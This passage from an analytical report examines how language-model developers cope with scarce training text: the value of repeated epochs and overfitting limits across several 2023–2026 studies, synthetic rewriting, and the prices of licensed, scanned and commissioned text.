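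Developers may be able to repeat the Chinese text more often than this. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) found that a scarce source mixed with plentiful text could be reused 15 to 20 times, based on more than 2,000 training runs, some of them multilingual. At 15 passes, every figure in the table becomes five times as large. The best number of passes varied with the size of the source, the model and the budget, so a developer could not safely assume 15 for a very large run.

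A Chinese company also does not have to train mostly on Chinese. A model can learn chemistry from English pages and answer questions about it in Chinese, and results from Kazdan and colleagues suggest that capable models increasingly treat a text and its translation as equivalent. That reduces the need for Chinese pages about chemistry, but it also means translating English pages into Chinese adds less new material than the token count implies. Neither English pages nor their translations can replace text about things people discuss mainly in Chinese, such as local law, regional history and everyday life.

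Much of that text exists but is closed to most developers. Stan reports that WeChat and Douyin, two of China's largest platforms, do not share data with outside developers, and that publishers have begun to prohibit AI training on their work. In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028, covering fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and finance. If the plan opens up text that companies now withhold, it would raise S for every developer with access.

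Many languages have far less text than Chinese. The pooled public datasets described earlier contained only 76 billion distinct tokens of Hindi. At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass over that text is enough to train a model with 3.8 billion parameters, so a developer who wanted to train a larger model only on that text would already be short of data.

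## What repeated text is worth within a run

A developer who runs short of text, whether in Hindi or in every language, can train on the same text again. A second pass takes as much computation as the first, but the model usually learns less from it. How much less determines how long a run can usefully continue once it has used all the text worth training on, and researchers have revised their estimates of this several times since 2023.

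### The 2023 formula

Most early large language models trained on their text only once, and some researchers advised against repeating any of it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested that advice with more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some trained for up to 1,500 epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained on 44 billion unique tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that trained on 178 billion tokens once.

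They summed up their runs with a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text:

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R* at about 15. For a stock of 100 trillion unique tokens, the formula gives these values, in trillions of new tokens:

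| Pass | Worth of this pass | Worth of all passes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 97 | 197 |
| 4 | 85 | 372 |
| 8 | 65 | 659 |
| 16 | 38 | 1,048 |
| 40 | 8 | 1,489 |

The fortieth pass takes as much computation as the first but adds about a thirteenth as much to the total. The total never exceeds U × (1 + R*), or 1,600 trillion, however many passes the developer makes. By this measure, the threefold allowance for repetition in the forecast's central estimate is modest, since a run reaches it in just over three passes.

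Extra computation can therefore substitute for text, but inefficiently. With 100 million unique tokens, the compute-optimal model for a single pass has about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues got their best loss from that text with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs, which took around 7,000 times as much computation.

The formula also has a flaw, which they pointed out themselves. Effective data can only grow as R grows, so the predicted loss can only fall. In practice, a model trained too many times on the same passages begins to memorise them and gets worse at predicting unfamiliar text, which is called overfitting. Some of the 2023 models, including ones trained for 44 epochs, overfitted partway through training, and their final loss was much higher than the formula predicted.

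### Measuring the value of a repeat

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measure the value of a repeated token directly from training runs. Their main experiment is a grid of 175 runs on web pages from Common Crawl, with five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, seven training lengths from 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, and 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs. For a given model size and training length, the runs differ only in their text. One run trains on D new tokens once, another on half as many twice, and so on up to a sixteenth as many 16 times.

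The researchers compared each run that repeated text with two others. One trained on the same unique text only once, which shows what the developer gained by continuing. To measure what the developer lost by having too little text, they used a run with the same total number of tokens, all of them new.

To put a value on the repeats, Chai and Xiong worked out how many new tokens a model of the same size would need, in a single pass, to reach the same loss. If that number is U_eq, then

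value of a repeated token = (U_eq − U) / (D − U).

A repeated token has a value of 1 if it is as good as a new one and 0 if it is useless. For example, a model with 59 million parameters read 25 billion unique tokens twice, and its loss matched that of a single pass over 46.2 billion new tokens. The second pass was therefore worth 21.2 billion new tokens, or 0.85 per repeated token. Such measurements are sensitive to small changes in loss. Chai and Xiong state loss in bits per byte, which averages the error over bytes of text instead of tokens. A change of 0.002 bits per byte, about the difference they regard as noise, could move the value anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

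On the grid, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one at every training length. After that, repeats lost value much faster in short runs than in long ones. At 5 tokens per parameter, the average repeat was worth about 0.9 of a new token after two epochs and zero or less after eight. At 300 tokens per parameter, it was worth about 0.65 after eight epochs.

The number of epochs at which the average repeat is worth half a new token follows

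R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24,

where D counts all tokens seen. This comes to between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, about eight at 100 and ten or eleven at 300. Model size makes hardly any difference once D/N is fixed. In the 2023 formula, the average repeat falls to half value only after about 25 epochs, whatever the length of the run.

Chai and Xiong also found a simple rule for the cost of repetition. Compared with a run on the same number of new tokens, a repeated run ends with an extra loss of about

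0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N/U.

Here N is the model's total number of parameters. The exponent is close to 1, so the extra loss is roughly proportional to the number of extra epochs and to the number of parameters per unique token. Four epochs at 20 tokens per parameter give z = 3 × 4/20 = 0.6 and an extra loss of about 0.01 bits per byte, which is hard to notice and agrees with the 2023 experiments. Sixteen epochs at the same ratio give z = 15 × 16/20 = 12 and an extra loss of about 0.29 bits per byte. For comparison, when models with 14 million and 2 billion parameters each read the same billion tokens once, their losses differed by only 0.15.

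The rule helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether large models tolerate repetition. If the unique text stays the same while the model grows, N/U rises and each repeat does more harm. In Chai and Xiong's experiments with a billion unique tokens, loss was lowest at about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and at fewer than four for one with 2 billion. If the unique text grows in proportion to the model, N/U stays the same. At 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed close to four for every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Until now, developers have mostly been able to enlarge the dataset along with the model, but a developer who has used all the public text can't, and should expect each larger model to tolerate fewer passes.

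### Where more computation stops helping

Under the effective-data formula, a repeated run is equivalent to a single pass over somewhere between U and D new tokens, so even if the repeats add nothing, it can do no worse than one pass over the U unique tokens. Chai and Xiong could compare 80 of their repeated runs with that single pass. Twenty-one ended with a higher loss, by as much as 3.21 bits per byte, so stopping after one epoch would have produced a better model. These 21 included every run that made 16 passes at 20 tokens per parameter or fewer.

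Chai and Xiong reject the older kind of formula because no value between 0 and 1 for a repeated token can reproduce the 21 bad runs. When they fitted an effective-data formula to the whole grid, its typical error was 13%. A formula that counted repeated tokens in full and then added a penalty based on z had a typical error of 3%.

The penalty also leads to a more important result. A developer with a fixed amount of text can spend additional computation on a larger model or on more epochs, and at first both lower the loss. But both also raise z, and eventually the penalty grows faster than the gain. The table shows where Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss for three amounts of unique text:

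| Unique tokens | Parameters | Epochs | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 164 million | 5.3 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1 billion | 297 million | 5.6 | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1.5 billion | 361 million | 6.1 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |

Beyond these points, using more computation in any way the grid covers raises the predicted loss. The third point is at the largest model in the grid, so the real minimum for 1.5 billion tokens may be outside the grid.

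This is the strongest evidence that a fixed amount of text puts a ceiling on what a training run can achieve. In these results, the model stops improving at a finite amount of computation, and a developer who uses more gets a worse model. If returns only diminished, a rich developer could keep buying small improvements.

The exact position of the ceiling is less certain than it looks in the table, because the minima come from fitted curves. Among the actual runs on 0.5 billion unique tokens, the one with the lowest loss, after a small adjustment for differences in the amount of text, used 361 million parameters and four epochs. That takes 4.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, more than the predicted 2.6 × 10¹⁸.

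In the first two rows, doubling the unique text roughly quadruples the computation a run can usefully apply. If this pattern held up to 100 trillion unique tokens, the limit would be around 10²⁹ FLOP, about 2,500 times the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B. That extrapolation covers a 200,000-fold increase in text, so it gives only a very rough idea of the limit. It also assumes that developers would train the way Chai and Xiong did, without using weight decay to discourage memorisation.

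### How far better training moves the ceiling

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can get from 200 million tokens of web text if computation is free. With the usual settings, they ran into a similar ceiling. Too many epochs raised the loss, and so did too many parameters: a model with 1.4 billion did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75. (They measured loss per token, so their figures are not comparable with those of Chai and Xiong.)

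They then adjusted weight decay separately for each model size. The largest models did best with about 30 times the usual amount, and with that change the ceiling disappeared. Loss kept falling as the models grew, and closely followed

0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would therefore reach a loss of 3.43.

Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further with ensembles. They trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of passages, and averaged their predictions. One theory is that this helps because each model picks up different useful patterns from the text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 that a single model would approach at infinite size. The estimated loss for infinitely many models of infinite size was 3.17.

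| Method | Best or limiting loss | Text needed to match it with the usual settings |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | about 460 million |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | about 1 billion |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite computation. Of the models actually trained, the best single model was worth 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five was worth 3.75 times as much. These gains are in addition to those from ordinary repetition, because the usual settings in the comparison already included the best number of epochs.

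An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this extra compute by having such an ensemble write new text and training a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

Chai and Xiong found that loss stops falling at a certain amount of computation, but that amount seems to depend heavily on how the developer trains. Even in the work of Kim and colleagues, loss on 200 million tokens approaches 3.17 and goes no lower, however much computation the developer adds. Getting below that takes more text or a better method. Extra epochs account for little of the progress. The best single models were trained for only 8 or 16 epochs, and most of the additional computation went into making models larger or training more of them.

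Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion unique tokens and found that loss fell with additional text at about the same rate for all three methods. This suggests that the roughly fivefold advantage would persist with much more text, although the estimate rests on several layers of fitted curves. They also used the approach to continue training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical web pages. They trained eight copies repeatedly on 4 billion tokens and averaged their predictions, which scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained with standard settings on all 73 billion available tokens.

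A real developer has a finite budget and needs to know how to divide it between parameters and epochs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for repetition to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U.

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new, and the last term contains the same combination of quantities that Chai and Xiong later found. P measures how badly a given training method handles repetition. Lovelace and colleagues then used a more flexible version of their formula and two older formulas to choose one model each for the same budget, 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and trained all three models. They report perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would match the model's uncertainty, so lower is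 better.

| Formula used to plan the run | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, with repeats counted as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The best plan used a much larger model and far fewer passes, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended putting extra computation into more epochs before more parameters. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the 2023 formula. Those constants came from another group's runs and fitted the 2023 models poorly, even for models trained on their text only once. With constants fitted to the right runs, the two analyses agreed.

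Raising weight decay tenfold reduced P by about 70%. It also made single-pass training slightly worse, so it helps only when a run repeats its text enough. With 250 million unique tokens, strong weight decay became better at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, October 2026) found that this approach still had a limit. For 100 million unique tokens, the formula of Lovelace and colleagues predicted that the best achievable loss would start to rise again between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. Baron and colleagues attributed this to the earlier recipe keeping weight decay and other settings the same for runs of every size and not using ensembles. With both changed, loss fell to 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and below 3.20 at 10²⁰, while the earlier recipe never got below 3.35.

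The best number of epochs depends just as strongly on the training method. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models on a billion unique tokens and varied the batch size, the number of passages a model processes before each update of its weights. Min also tried other changes, such as joining the documents into new sequences for every epoch. The table gives the number of epochs with the lowest loss:

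| Training method | 153 million parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Usual batch size | 40 | 8 |
| Best batch size | 112 | 20 |
| Best batch size and other changes | 240 | 32 |

For the larger model, the loss fell from 3.12 to 2.95. On the same amount of web text, Chai and Xiong had found that models with 1 and 2 billion parameters did best after about four epochs. A figure such as "five epochs" therefore depends on the training method as much as on the text.

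The improvement makes training take longer. Small batches probably help because they make each update noisier, which hinders memorisation, but they also require many more updates. Each update has to wait for the one before, so adding chips can speed up the run only so much. By Min's extrapolation, a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens could need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best loss. Even with unlimited chips, a developer would have to stop much sooner and accept a worse model.

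Other methods have produced smaller gains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on an extra copy of each passage with some tokens hidden at random. When added to strong weight decay, this had the same effect as about 1.3 times as much unique text. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that, on repeated text, models that run the same layers several times instead of adding new ones matched the best larger models with 2.2 times less computation. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), a model with 336 million parameters read 7.4 million tokens of Korean 32 times. Its loss fell to a minimum of 4.89 after about five epochs and then rose to 7.61. Replacing some input tokens with random ones lowered the final loss to 6.87, so it slowed the overfitting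 but did not prevent it.

Multiplying these factors together could overstate the combined gain. All the methods make memorisation harder in some way, so a developer who already uses one may gain less from the next.

### When only part of the text repeats

In most of these experiments, the model trained on every document equally often. Real datasets repeat some documents more than others, because deduplication misses some copies and developers deliberately repeat the sources they prefer. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) had already found that repeating even a small fraction of the text can severely harm a model's performance.

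In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) expressed that damage as wasted computation. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, drawing 90% of the tokens from new documents and 10% from a pool of repeated documents. Because the 10% share was fixed, a smaller pool meant more repeats of each document.

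The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. The model with 344 million parameters did worst when it read a pool of about 4.5 million tokens about 155 times. A run without repetition would have reached the same loss with 67% of the computation, so repeating a tenth of the text in effect wasted a third of the computation. The smallest model did worst with a pool of 50,000 tokens, read about 1,400 times, which wasted 19% of its computation.

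At its worst, repetition raised the loss by 1% to 4%, depending on the run. These increases look small, but the loss curve is so flat at this stage that even a small improvement takes a lot of computation.

A mid-sized pool of repeated text is probably worst because it is small enough for the model to memorise but large enough that doing so takes up capacity needed for general patterns. A tiny pool takes little capacity to memorise, and a very large one repeats so few times that the model learns from it much as it would from new text. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a simple linear regression with duplicated data points, so the effect isn't peculiar to language models.

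For larger models, the most harmful combination was a larger pool repeated fewer times. The most harmful number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. This trend can't hold at all model sizes, since it implies that the most harmful pool for a model with more than about 60 billion parameters would be one used less than once in training, so it is not much use for predicting which numbers of repeats will harm the largest models.

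These results are compatible with the finding of Sedova and colleagues that developers can reuse a scarce source 15 to 20 times within a mixture, because the two groups measured different things. Sedova and colleagues tested their models on the scarce kind of text, such as German, and the developer in their experiments had no more of it. Chudnovsky and colleagues drew the repeated and new documents from the same source, so every repeat replaced equally good new text. A developer who wants good German may therefore benefit from repeating a German textbook, but accidental copies of ordinary web pages are a waste.

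The timing of repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same tokens the same number of times but changed when the repeats came. Training on each portion of the dataset several times in a row, instead of returning to it once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. The kind of text also made a difference. After 16 epochs, the loss of a model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss of one trained on books had not risen.

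### From a billion tokens to a hundred trillion

The experiments on the ceiling are tiny compared with the runs the forecast covers. Chai and Xiong found it using 0.5 to 1.5 billion unique tokens, and Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on about 20,000 times as many. The 2023 experiments were larger, with up to 178 billion unique tokens, but they used ordinary weight decay and a formula that later work has overturned.

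In one test, Lovelace and colleagues had 500 million unique tokens and a compute budget of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that budget would train a 500-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, 20 times as many as they had. With strong weight decay, their formula gave a model five times that size, with 2.5 billion parameters, trained for four epochs. It reached a perplexity of 16.63, the lowest of any model they trained on that text.

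Now suppose that a developer some years from now has 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP and wants to train a sparse model at 240 tokens per active parameter. The compute-optimal run has about 19 trillion active parameters and 4,500 trillion tokens. The developer finds only 180 trillion unique tokens, probably including images and video, which is 25 times too few. Following the same approach, it could train a model five times larger for five epochs:

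6 × (93 × 10¹²) × (5 × 180 × 10¹²) ≈ 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The run uses the same amount of compute as before, because the model is five times larger and trains on a fifth as many tokens. If the approach still works at this scale, the developer has a sensible way to use the whole compute budget even with a 25-fold shortage of text. But that budget is more than ten billion times larger than the one in the experiment.

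The extrapolation could easily fail for sparse models. If only active parameters count towards the harm from repetition, z = 4 × 93/180, or about 2, and the rule from Chai and Xiong gives an extra loss of roughly 0.04 bits per byte. But if the model uses a thirtieth of its parameters at a time, it stores about 2,800 trillion parameters. Counting all of them makes z about 62, and every run in the grid with z above 11.3 ended worse than a single pass. Chai and Xiong trained only dense models, so their results can't show which count is right. Experiments with repeated layers hint that stored parameters are the right count, since *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* found that overfitting followed the number of stored parameters and not the number of layers a token passed through.

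Other evidence suggests that very large runs may tolerate more repetition than small ones. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves for a simple linear model that repeats keep their value for more epochs as the dataset grows, and supports this with experiments. Kazdan and colleagues' work on paraphrases suggests the opposite, because it implies that, for a capable model, 180 trillion unique tokens already contain a great deal of repetition within the first epoch.

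## Rising cost or sudden stop: the price of additional text

Another pass over the same text requires only more computation, but after enough passes it adds little or does harm. The developer can then bring back web pages it had filtered out, have a model rewrite the pages it kept, license an archive, scan books or pay people to write. The prices of these options differ by a factor of more than a million per token. A developer short of public text will carry on at greater expense or give up depending on the marginal cost, which is the cost of the next useful token.

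### What a million tokens cost

Every token costs something to train on, whatever its source. Take a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token. By the formula C = 6ND, one pass over a million tokens takes

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $3 an hour, the top of the range Tramel gave in February 2026. The pass would then take 750 seconds and cost about 60 cents.

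That is nearly the whole price of repeated text and weaker web pages, because the developer already has them on disk. But the model learns less from them. If it learns a third as much from a weak page as from a good new one, the developer pays about $1.90 for the equivalent of a million good tokens.

Rewriting text adds little cost. Tramel estimates that a model with 3 billion parameters, running on H100 chips, can rewrite web text for 1.4 to 3.5 cents per million tokens. A model with 12 billion parameters costs 5 to 9 cents per million. A model with 50 billion active parameters would add about 40 cents per million if its chips ran as efficiently as they do in training.

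Licensed books are at the expensive extreme. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's table of deals, HarperCollins licensed non-fiction titles to Microsoft in November 2024 for $5,000 each, split equally between author and publisher. A 100,000-word book is about 125,000 tokens, so its licence costs about $40,000 per million tokens, while the licence for an 80,000-word book costs about $50,000 per million.

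Buying and scanning a book is far cheaper than licensing it. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars buying and scanning millions of books, which suggests roughly $10 a book, or $80 per million tokens. An American court ruled in 2025 that this was fair use, so developers now have a cheaper lawful route to many titles than Microsoft could count on when it made its HarperCollins deal in 2024.

Forum text costs about as much as scanned books. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year, and Tramel estimates that 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text are available from forums of this kind. If Reddit supplies 1 trillion of them, the first year's fee is $60 per million tokens.

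A developer could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues imagine ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day. They would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Seventy trillion words is about 88 trillion tokens, so a wage bill of $300 billion works out at

$300 billion / 88 million = about $3,400 per million tokens.

This is optimistic, because it assumes everyone works every day of the year and writes as fast as a typist can copy. Text from a writer who earns $30 and finishes 500 words an hour costs $48,000 per million tokens, slightly more per token than the HarperCollins licence for a book of 100,000 words.

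| Source | Price per million tokens, before training | Price of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats and weaker web text | close to nothing | close to nothing |
| Rewriting by a small model | 1 to 9 cents | $1 million to $9 million |
| Forum licence | about $60 | $6 billion |
| Scanned books | about $80 | $8 billion |
| Commissioned writing, at typing speed | about $3,400 | $340 billion |
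| Book licences | about $40,000 | $4 trillion |

For comparison, one training pass over 100 trillion tokens costs this developer about $60 million. Some of the figures in the last column are hypothetical, because forums don't hold 100 trillion tokens, and that much text would fill 800 million different books, several times the number ever published.

The table also makes purchased text look more expensive than it is in use. A developer pays for computation in every run, but it pays for a text once and can train on it for as long as the licence lasts. If it uses licensed books in 20 runs, with four passes in each, the $40,000 it paid for a million tokens covers 80 million tokens of training, or $500 per million. Scanned books used in the same way cost $1 per million, not much more than the computation. The developer can keep using scans indefinitely, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe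 the large licences as giving access for a limited time, so it has to fit its runs on licensed text into that period.

### What developers spend on data

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list these prices for some of the largest text licences:

| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | over $250 million for five years |
| Reddit | Google | about $60 million a year |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
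| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | at least $16 million a year |
| Wiley | Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Perplexity | $23 million |
| Taylor & Francis | Microsoft | about $10 million |

The first four come to about $150 million a year. Most deals are private, so the real total is certainly higher. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) draws on a list of 99 deals kept by Rob Kelly, a former seller of magazine archives, and mentions a little-discussed $100 million agreement between The New York Times and Google. New deals keep appearing. On 30 November 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported a multi-year agreement between Meta and the publisher of Vogue and The New Yorker.

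These licences are weaker evidence of a shortage of training text than they seem. Kelly told The Media Copilot that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but that training is now the emphasis in only 40 to 50%. Buyers increasingly pay for the right to look up an article when a user asks a question, which they would want even if they had more training text than they could use. Some may also be paying to avoid a lawsuit.

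The prices are also a poor measure of what text costs to produce. News Corp's journalists had already written the archive, and giving OpenAI a copy takes nothing away from it, which is why Kelly calls the income "gravy". A publisher can therefore accept almost any price that makes up for the readers it expects to lose, and what it gets depends on bargaining and court rulings. Licence fees could halve or double without any change in the amount of text in the world.

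Depue gives a much larger figure for the whole data business. He puts spending with outside suppliers at about $7 billion a year, not counting the laboratories' own efforts, and expects laboratories to spend over $100 billion a year by 2030. Spending would have to nearly double every year for four years to grow that much. This is one industry insider's forecast, and his essay doesn't break down either number.

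Most of that money probably doesn't buy text for pretraining, since the four annual fees above are only 2% of $7 billion. Depue describes a market moving towards tasks and examples made by experts. Mercor, one of the best-known suppliers, hires specialists such as lawyers and doctors to produce training material. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put its 2025 revenue at an annual rate of $450 million, and Depue repeats a rumour that the rate has since reached $2 billion. Even $100 billion spent on the imaginary typists would buy only about 29 trillion tokens, slightly less than DeepSeek-V4's dataset.

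### Text that a model rewrites

Synthetic text, which a model writes or rewrites, is the only cheap source that can grow to any size. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, according to Villalobos and colleagues. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year. How much another model can learn from such text matters more than its volume.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested this in October 2026 and, unlike most earlier studies, charged each run for the computation spent on rewriting. Their models turned each web page into a mathematical explanation, a list of questions and answers, a table or a tutorial. If a fraction R of the D training tokens are rewrites, the total computation is

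C = 6ND + 4N_r × R × D,

where N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter. The rewriter spends 2N_r operations per token on reading the original and another 2N_r on writing the new version.

In one set of experiments, natural text was plentiful and a small outside model, SmolLM2, did the rewriting. The best share of rewrites in the training mixture rose with the compute budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. At the larger budget, Roberts and colleagues trained a model with 22 billion parameters on that mixture. Its average loss on 16 kinds of text was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for the same model trained only on natural text. Rewriting added less than 2% to the computation.

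However, the improvement varied widely across the 16 sources. A third of it came from one collection of computer code, where the loss fell from 1.106 to 0.694. On two collections of ordinary web pages, the mixture was very slightly worse. SmolLM2 had trained on a lot of code that was missing from the experiment's natural text, so its rewrites probably passed on some of what it had learned from that code. A developer whose dataset already includes that code would gain less.

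The other experiments are closer to the situation of a leading laboratory, which has no stronger model to learn from. Roberts and colleagues limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of web text. For each final model, they trained a rewriter of the same size for one pass over those tokens, then used 1,000 pages rewritten by a stronger model to teach it to follow instructions. Its rewrites could therefore contain little information from outside the original text.

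With natural text alone, models overfit when the compute budget exceeded the equivalent of three passes over the text. The best mixtures of natural text and rewrites beat the best natural-only run at all four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with a budget equivalent to three passes to 71% with a budget equivalent to 24. By the compute formula, the run with the 24-pass budget processed about 81 billion tokens. It made nearly five passes over the original text and trained on rewrites totalling more than eleven times the original's length. The lowest loss still fell slightly between the two largest budgets, from about 1.169 to 1.165.

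Other studies find that rewriting works better than repetition, within limits. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text the 2022 rule recommends. They trained the rewriter to stay faithful to its source and to favour material the model had not yet learned. Their method was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much unique text as plain repetition.

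Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models and found that the benefit of synthetic text depends heavily on its kind. With large datasets, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten pages alone were no better than web text, and invented textbook chapters alone were clearly worse. However, the natural text in these experiments was unfiltered, so some of the benefit of rewriting may have come from cleaning that a developer could otherwise do with a good filter.

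Some researchers doubt that the benefit of paraphrasing will last as models grow. Roberts and colleagues cite a projection that paraphrases stop helping models above 7 billion parameters. Their 22-billion-parameter model is evidence against that projection, but it trained on plentiful natural text. Their largest model trained on scarce text had 3 billion parameters, so nobody has publicly shown that a laboratory can stretch 100 trillion tokens the way they stretched 5 billion.

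Rewriting also can't supply facts that the original lacks. If nobody has published how a factory calibrates its machines, rewriting every engineering page on the web won't reveal it. Depue calls such unpublished knowledge the "dark matter" of the internet and argues that no gain in efficiency can replace it.

### The argument that cost rises without a stop

The range of sources and prices suggests an argument against any sudden end to training on more text:

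1. However much text a developer has used, some further input would still lower the loss.
2. Every kind of further input has a finite price.
3. The benefit from each kind falls gradually as the developer uses more of it.
4. So a developer can always buy some further improvement, at a rising cost, and never meets a sudden stop.

The first premise is probably true if "input" includes text that nobody has written yet. People keep writing, most of what organisations know is unpublished, and a developer can pay people to write about almost anything. The premise is false if the developer has only a fixed set of text and a fixed way of training, because the loss can then reach a minimum that more computation doesn't lower. The premise also needs a limit, because no input can push the loss below that of an ideal predictor, although the loss approaches that level gradually.

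The claim that everything has a price is weaker, because some owners refuse to sell at any price a developer would offer. One reader replied to Depue's essay that most large companies will never let a laboratory keep their data, because the data gives them an advantage over competitors. The people who wrote private messages never agreed to a sale, and the law may forbid one. Paying also doesn't always secure the text. In its settlement with authors over pirated books, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to delete the files.

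But a developer can often find a substitute. If a medical publisher won't license its textbook, the developer can hire doctors to write another, because it needs useful text about medicine rather than those particular sentences. Substitution fails when only one organisation knows the facts, as with a company's failed experiments or a hospital's records. The premise is therefore roughly true of text in general, though there are many particular texts for which it is false.

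Within any one source, the benefit of more text usually falls gradually. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, limited text adds B/D^β to the loss. If β is 0.3, each doubling of the dataset cuts that term by 19%. The next doubling needs twice as many new tokens and removes 19% of what is left, so each unit of improvement costs about two and a half times as much, even if the price per token stays the same.

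The price of a token rises in large steps. Once a developer has exhausted the public web and the value of rewriting it, the next few trillion tokens cost $60 to $80 per million, and tokens after that cost thousands of dollars per million. A developer that has used 100 trillion unique tokens and has another $1 billion to spend can commission about 0.3 trillion more at $3,400 per million. This enlarges its dataset by 0.3% and reduces the part of the loss due to limited text by less than 0.1%. The same $1 billion would pay for the computation to train on 1,600 trillion tokens, so the developer will probably spend it on a larger model or on rewriting.

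The argument gives good reason to think that there is no particular token after which improvement becomes impossible. But developers have limited budgets, so a steep enough rise in cost would stop them almost as effectively as a shortage.

Budgets might grow to match if, as Depue argues, an additional dataset becomes more valuable as models improve. His reason is that a system that does all of a job is worth much more than one that does 99% of it. This is plausible for narrow, expensive material, such as records of how accountants handle unusual cases, where a few million well-chosen tokens could let a model do the whole job. It is much less convincing for general text bought by the trillion tokens, because the extra text mostly repeats what the model already knows. Villalobos and colleagues likewise think that hiring people to write could be worthwhile for certain kinds of data but is unlikely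 to be an economical way to enlarge the general supply.

### Expensive text, a floor on loss and a price nobody will pay

People who say that models have "hit a wall" on data may have any of several situations in mind, which call for different responses.

A developer runs out of cheap fresh text once it has used all the public text worth training on. It then has to repeat or rewrite text it already has, or buy more. This raises its costs, but its models can keep improving.

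A floor on loss is the lowest loss a developer can reach with a given set of text and training method, however much computation it adds. A developer could in principle reach that floor while plenty of cheap text was still available, if it chose not to collect more.

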